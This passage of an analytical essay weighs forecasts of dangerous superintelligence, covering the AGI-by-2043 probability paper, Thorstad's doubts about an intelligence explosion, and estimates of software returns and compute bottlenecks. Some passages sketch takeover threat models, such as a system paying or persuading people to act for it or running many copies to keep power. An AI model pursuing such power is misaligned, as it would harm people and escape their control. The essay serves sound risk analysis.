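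Their forum post, also called *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, drew a long discussion. One reader experimented with the accompanying calculator and found that the result depends heavily on the chance that an AGI needs less than a thousandth of the computation the paper attributes to a brain.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the paper. He argued that if the brain figure were right, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet computers already matched people on many visual tasks. Similarly, if driving occupies a hundredth of a brain, a self-driving car should need at least 10^18 FLOP per second, but he thought the cars of 2023 used about 10^14.

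Sanders called this an excellent argument and admitted he was reluctant to change his mind. He replied that a similar forecast for driving, made in 2010, would have given a range from 10^14 to 10^23, so the real figure would have fallen within the range, at the low end. He also thought the cars were still worse than people at learning a new city, or at understanding a firefighter who waves them around a burning car. Perhaps those abilities require the extra computation.

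That is possible, but a range that spans a factor of a billion is hard to contradict with any single example. When a real case is at the very bottom of the range, the middle is probably too high. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final forecast would then be between 0.65% and 0.9%.

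With Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 matches a brain and costs $2.50 an hour, so the hardware of 2023 was already cheap enough and only the software was missing. Someone who believed that might put the running-cost condition at 90%. The forecast would rise to

0.4% × 0.90 / 0.16 ≈ 2.2%

Even if we completely changed our minds about the paper's most doubtful number, the forecast would rise only to about 2%, provided the other nine stayed the same.

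### Are the conditions independent?

Several readers objected that the conditions are correlated, since cheap AI would encourage people to build more chip factories. But correlated conditions can still be multiplied if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of becoming cheap to run, and chip production has a 40% chance of expanding massively if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which makes 25% overall. The chance that both happen is 50% times 40%, or 20%. Multiplying 50% by the overall 25% would wrongly give 12.5%.

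Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they used conditional probabilities. They gave 46% for chips and power on the assumption that the world is already well on the way to transformative AGI, and would have given a much lower figure otherwise.

It is hard to imagine such a world consistently, though, and some of the numbers seem to assume the present one. In the forum discussion, one reader pointed out that the 0.5% yearly chance of a depression seems to come from history, although an economy in which AI already does much of the work would be very different from past economies. Another noted that a war over Taiwan threatens AI mainly because Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips. If chip production has expanded massively, many of the new factories will probably be elsewhere. Sanders accepted that the Taiwan estimate might be too pessimistic for this reason.

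The last five numbers should also change whenever the first five do, because the chance of derailment depends on how long development takes. Together, the last five give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment over twenty years. If the technology were ready by 2030, only seven years of risk would remain. Assuming the risk is spread evenly over time, the 38% would become 0.38^(7/20), or about 71%. Even that is too low, because a war in 2029 would have to delay AI by fourteen years to push it past 2043. Sanders agreed that such events matter much less if transformative AGI comes early. Raising one number and leaving the rest alone, as in the calculation that gave 2%, therefore understates the effect of the change.

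### Do all the steps have to happen?

If ten conditions each have a 90% chance, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. To reach 50%, they would have to average about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think the world is like that. They say a high forecast requires great confidence about many separate things, which they don't have. One reader of the forum post added that businesses routinely multiply a chain of percentages to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works reasonably well.

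Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps works for a shop because a customer can't buy without reaching the checkout. In AI, though, faster progress in one area can often make up for slower progress in another. If AGI becomes affordable once software and chips together have improved 10,000-fold, a hundredfold gain in each would be enough, but so would a 10,000-fold gain in software alone. A forecaster who requires a hundredfold gain in both, and gives each a 50% chance, gets 25% and leaves out every other combination that would be enough.

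Christiano illustrated this point with an example of five quantities, each as likely to be above average as below it. Their sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only about 3% of the time. He thought the paper had calculated something like the 3%. Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional. Christiano answered that this didn't help, because a war or a shortage of chips makes AGI harder to build without making it impossible.

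Christiano withdrew part of this criticism when he saw that the running-cost estimate already combines software and hardware. But chips and learning speed still appear as separate conditions, and both would matter less if the software were good enough.

The list is also one-sided, with five events that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. Another reader suggested three that could: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 after all, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it still rises to more than 3%.

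This reader conceded that a delay of decades would be hard to make up, but adding three small probabilities, no more speculative than those in the paper, changed the answer by a factor of 35. Sanders called the suggestion "very reasonable". The forecast is too sensitive to such additions to show whether the true chance is nearer to 1% or 15%.

### Danger without robots or low wages

The paper's definition of transformative AGI matters more than its arithmetic to whether humanity will encounter a dangerous superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that transformative AGI is a much higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI". A machine that outperformed every scientist in the world but cost $1,000 an hour would not meet their definition. Sanders said the chance of AGI by 2043 was "much, much higher" than the chance of transformative AGI. He also called creating beings that might become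 more powerful than humanity a "scary, scary thing".

The table removes the conditions that a dangerous system might not need, one after another, and keeps all the other numbers from the paper.

| What the forecast requires | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All ten conditions | 0.4% |
| No limit on running cost | 2.5% |
| …and no robots | 4.2% |
| …and no massive expansion of chips and power | 9% |
| …and no need to learn faster than humans | 23% |

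A reader of the forum post worked out the third and fourth results, which the discussion rounded to 4% and 9%. Leaving robots out of the forecast is easy to justify, because a dangerous system could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Sanders agreed that an AGI could have great influence this way, though he thought it would be silly to say that all work had been automated if everyone except the chief executive still had to go to the office. He also had a good argument that robots would hold back the automation of physical work. Many people would gladly operate robots by remote control for $1 an hour, but hardly any company hires them, so the robots themselves can't be good enough yet.

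Dropping the expansion of chips and power is more debatable. Sanders mentioned a range of 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP for training an early AGI, and even the bottom of that range is 6,000 times Grok 4's training run. If he is right, a dangerous system needs far more chips too. But the range rests largely on the same high estimate of the brain's computation, so anyone who rejects the 16% should also doubt the 46%.

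Taking over and keeping power might also require running many copies of a system cheaply for years. If so, running costs would matter, though they matter much less for a single attack.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the effective strength of its keys. If forging a signature took 2^128 steps before, it would now take about 2^64.

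The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, or nearly $1,700 an hour. That is 67 times the paper's limit of $25 an hour, so by this standard the system was far too expensive to be transformative. But many criminal groups and every government could afford $100,000, which is what a $25-an-hour employee costs for two years. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one.

### How the numbers look in 2026

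Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

If prices fell 13-fold a year, a price of $250,000 an hour would reach $25 in 3.6 years, and one of $2.5 million would take 4.5 years. The paper's cost condition could therefore be met long before 2043, even if its estimate of the brain were correct.

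A weakness of this calculation is that a benchmark score can get cheaper only after some model has reached it. Once developers know how to solve a type of problem, they can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and leave out whatever the task doesn't need. The trend therefore shows how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, but gives little indication of what it would cost to create a new one. It also doesn't cover the jobs that no AI can do at any price, and the paper's definition includes nearly all of those.

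The trend is more directly relevant to danger. If one laboratory builds a dangerous system at enormous expense, the same ability may cost 13 times less a year later and 169 times less after two years. An attack like the one on HAWK would then cost about $600. The danger would be limited to a few rich companies for only a short time.

Part of the case for taking the forecast seriously was Sanders's forecasting record. He came 15th out of about 10,000 people in SciCast, a science and technology forecasting tournament. He advised readers not to give this result much weight. Most of the tournament's questions were about events months or a few years away, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI twenty years ahead.

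AI has recently progressed faster than most short-term forecasts predicted. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting all sorts of events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

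Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

These results don't refute a forecast about 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected rapid progress on tests and slow progress towards replacing swimming instructors, and both could still happen. Eighteen months is also a short period, and forecasters who have been too cautious may overcorrect. But people who thought the paper's first three numbers were too low have more evidence for that view now than in 2023.

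Sanders also said what would change his mind. If self-driving taxis still struggle with crowded car parks in 2030, he will think AGI is further away. If they have spread across the United States but remain rare elsewhere, his forecast will stay the same. If they can quickly learn the signs and rules of any new country, he will think AGI is much closer. Self-driving taxis test his view better than any mathematics benchmark because they require the kind of real-world learning that he expects to be slow.

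### Could the money run out?

The paper gives severe depressions only a 5% chance of derailing transformative AGI. The economic argument for derailment is stronger in 2026, because AI companies now depend on huge amounts of investment and borrowing, and a crash could start with them.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, from November 2026, reports on Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

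The operating loss is only about 3% of revenue, which is small for a company growing this fast. The spending commitments are far more worrying. They equal 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to nearly $90 billion a year, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can pay if it keeps growing, but not if growth stops now. At 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

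Other companies have borrowed on a similar scale. According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, a Reuters report from November 2026, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. Both companies look healthy while this continues, but if one gets into trouble, the other loses either a customer and an investment or a supplier and an investor. The Bank also warned that share prices depend on AI producing the profits investors expect.

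Falling prices make this worse. A company may spend billions of dollars on a model and find a year later that competitors offer the same ability for a thirteenth of the price, which leaves it little time to earn its money back. Under Dettmers's rule, each step forward also costs exponentially more than the last. A sceptic can therefore plausibly argue that the next generation of models will cost more than anyone can recover, and that lenders will notice and stop lending before anybody has built a dangerous superintelligence.

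### Would a crash prevent an encounter or delay it?

A crash would slow AI development, because companies would cancel data centres, postpone large training runs and dismiss researchers. But one reader of the forum post pointed out that past financial crises had no visible effect on the size of AI models, the computation used to train them or the strength of chess programs. The same reader allowed that investment might matter more once the best models became extremely expensive. A leading AI experiment cost very little in 2008, whereas the best models are now extremely expensive, so past crises are a poor guide to the effect of a crash today.

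But most of what the money bought would survive. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in place and other companies used them. A bankrupt AI company's creditors would likewise want to sell or rent out its chips, probably at low prices. Its trained models would also survive, and a buyer could copy them for almost nothing. If one of those models was already dangerous, a crash might make an encounter more likely by passing it to a less careful owner.

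If nobody had built a dangerous system yet, the length of the delay would depend on how quickly the cost of building one fell. If that cost was $100 billion at the time of the crash, and nobody afterwards would spend more than $100 million on a single project, it would have to fall a thousandfold before anyone built one.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| 13-fold, like the cost of a fixed benchmark score | 2.7 years |
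| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 1.3-fold, like the improvement per dollar from NVIDIA's A100 to its GB300 | 26 years |

The first row is too optimistic about progress. Its 13-fold figure is for abilities that already exist, and much of the fall came from investment that a crash would cut off. The third row assumes that software doesn't improve, but researchers can look for better methods on the chips they already have. A delay of five to fifteen years seems a reasonable guess, and it would be shorter if governments decided that AI was too important to their armed forces to be left to the market.

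Such a delay could make the forecast for 2043 come true, and it could be valuable if people used it to learn how to control these systems. It would prevent an encounter permanently only if the cost stopped falling while it was still more than any company or government would ever pay. The present kind of chip probably has a couple of decades of improvement left, and for the cost to stop falling, researchers would also have to run out of better methods.

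## Thorstad's objection: does research get too hard for AI to keep improving itself?

If AI systems take over the search for better AI, each improvement could help them find the next one sooner. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Thorstad thinks philosophers have believed in it too easily. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

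Thorstad objects mainly that defenders of an intelligence explosion predict extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He also doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

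Curves like this have misled people before. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, spending a billion inflation-adjusted dollars on drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one.

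His most important example is computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year. Thorstad argues that machines would have the same trouble as human researchers, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

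He also expects bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the other steps become. Similarly, an AI that designed a chip in an instant would still have to wait for people to mine the materials, build the factory and generate the power. Physics also limits progress, since the best transistors are only about ten atoms across.

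Finally, Thorstad suggests that intelligence may grow more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on the usual measures.

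But, as with Epoch AI's index, whether a gain is linear depends on the measure. In the chess rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. One candidate is now the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase a year. This roughly keeps up with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. However, the measure covers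 only software and research tasks, and nobody knows whether a two-day task takes twice as much intelligence as a one-day task.

### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability by pointing out that Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two objections, and both seem right. He replies first that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, so it doesn't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines.

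Bostrom's defence is more elaborate. He writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the effort that each extra unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For example, a machine could read the entire Library of Congress, or a programmer could find the one missing insight. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that Bostrom hopes for a missing insight without giving evidence that there is one.

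The mathematical part of Bostrom's defence relies on Moore's law. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit of capacity halves each time. If the machine starts to supply the effort itself, growth becomes explosive. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, as Bloom and colleagues showed, and that capacity is not intelligence.

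The growth in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while research effort grew 18-fold. The effort per extra transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. This is a slower fall than Bostrom assumed, but in his equation it would still produce an explosion if intelligence rose in step with capacity. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his claim that intelligence does not rise in step with capacity.

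### Counting doublings

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces the argument about intelligence with a number, r, that researchers can try to measure. Software "doubles" when the same computers can do twice as much research, for instance by running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

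Suppose that one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and that two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

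In general, when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
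| 1 | equally long | 3 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 3.6 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 7 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If r stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings within the first 3.4 years, but r would fall towards zero as software approached its limits.

In Thorstad's best example, computer chips, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5. Forethought gives similar figures for the price of computing, about 5 to 7, but warns that they may be somewhat too high. The 18-fold fall in research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, because with an r of 5, progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and each doubling of chip performance doubled the number of AI researchers.

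### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's central estimates include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems like the party guest list.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with the figure for image recognition and adjust it to describe AI that does all the research without getting any more computers:

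| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Down, because the compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers get no larger machines on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

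They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and stress how much of this is guesswork. Their first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, the final result would have been about 1.0, on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

Even with an r of 1.2, an explosion might not go very far. Suppose that software can still improve by ten orders of magnitude and that r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero along the way. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way through, when software is almost 50 times better, and progress then slows. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

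Tadepalli objects that such models treat researchers as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work a given amount of compute does on tasks AI can handle) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can handle). An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

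An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result a lot.

Tadepalli's model also accounts for Thorstad's bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited compute for them, while people concentrate on the other 10%. By Thorstad's arithmetic, research could go at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's formula puts the limit at about 370 times, because extra work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on others. This limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

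### Do experiments need more computers?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips doesn't, the new researchers may have to wait to run their tests.

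Past data don't settle how serious this is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite results from two models. In the basic model, researchers and compute can easily replace each other, so more AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips. The other model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the leading AI models. In that model, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

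Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* likewise warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress doesn't make experiments much cheaper. Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't account for this bottleneck, so it is too high if experiments seriously constrain progress.

Forethought replies that better software makes experiments need less compute, and that researchers can often learn what they need from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Improvements such as better prompting need few chips. The *AI 2027* forecasters asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected to make progress only 40% more slowly.

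Davidson and Houlden take a position in between. They imagine an AI company that replaces every researcher with 30 equally good AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but in their simple model it speeds up progress only about 15-fold, partly because the company has no more chips than before. That gain would still be enormous, but it could be much smaller if full-scale experiments turn out to be essential.

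Training also takes time, currently about three months for a leading model. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a run could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

### Chips and factories

If software research does run short of computers, AI might eventually help to supply them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops and give rough odds that each could keep accelerating by itself:

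| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip design | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to produce the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including the mining | Years to build a factory | 80% |

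They put the chance at about 90% with all three together, leaving aside regulation and war. Chip production has the best odds of the three because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, as long as they don't run out of raw materials. Thorstad is right that nobody could make mines and factories thousands of times faster overnight, so this loop would start slowly. It also requires robots much better than those of 2026.

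In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip design together are not enough to keep AI progress accelerating. AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while machines build more chip factories, and progress speeds up only later.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already contributes enough to research to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Each extra point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, so a doubling of efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling would have to make research twice as productive, which would require a gain of roughly 15% per point.

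They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was about four times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

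People are poor judges of their own productivity, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't make discoveries four times as fast if the experiments still take a week. The 9% is a rough calculation from reports of this kind, so it could easily be too high. It is also an average over the whole period since coding agents first appeared, and the latest models may already be above it.

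Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be brief or narrow. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can only double its speed, and further gains must come from elsewhere. The acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check, such as mathematics and programming, though such work includes breaking into computers.

### Reaching the danger threshold slowly

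Suppose Thorstad is right and r for software is only 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take more than a thousand years, and there is no explosion. But the first three take only seven years. If the danger threshold is three doublings away, people will encounter a dangerous system within seven years, despite the later slowdown.

These calculations also start late, because they assume that AI can already do all AI research. Such a system is at least as good as human researchers in one of the fields that Carlsmith thinks bring power, so it may be near or past the danger threshold before the first doubling begins. Software can also improve quickly at first even if progress is slowing. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still becomes about 30 times better in under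 a year.

Humanity could also build a dangerous superintelligence without AI improving itself, since people built all the AI systems up to the early 2020s with little help from AI. Chips improved steadily for 43 years despite diminishing returns, while research effort kept growing. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion. But twenty years is very soon when the question is whether humanity will ever encounter a dangerous superintelligence.

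Thorstad knows that some arguments for catastrophic risk, including Carlsmith's, don't need an intelligence explosion, but he says they face extra hurdles. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. Less extreme systems may be unable to destroy humanity, which would probably survive even a deliberate attempt to wipe it out with every existing nuclear weapon. And if the threat is far off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it.

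These are good reasons to think a slow approach would be safer. People would have longer to study each new system and strengthen their defences, which could raise the danger threshold. But the hurdles concern what happens when a powerful system arrives, or how urgently people should prepare for one, and are not reasons to think it will never arrive.

Diminishing returns would prevent an encounter only if r were well below 1, the danger threshold were many doublings away, and people stopped adding researchers and chips. Thorstad gives some support for the first condition but doesn't try to show the second. In 2026, companies are still adding chips as fast as they can get them.
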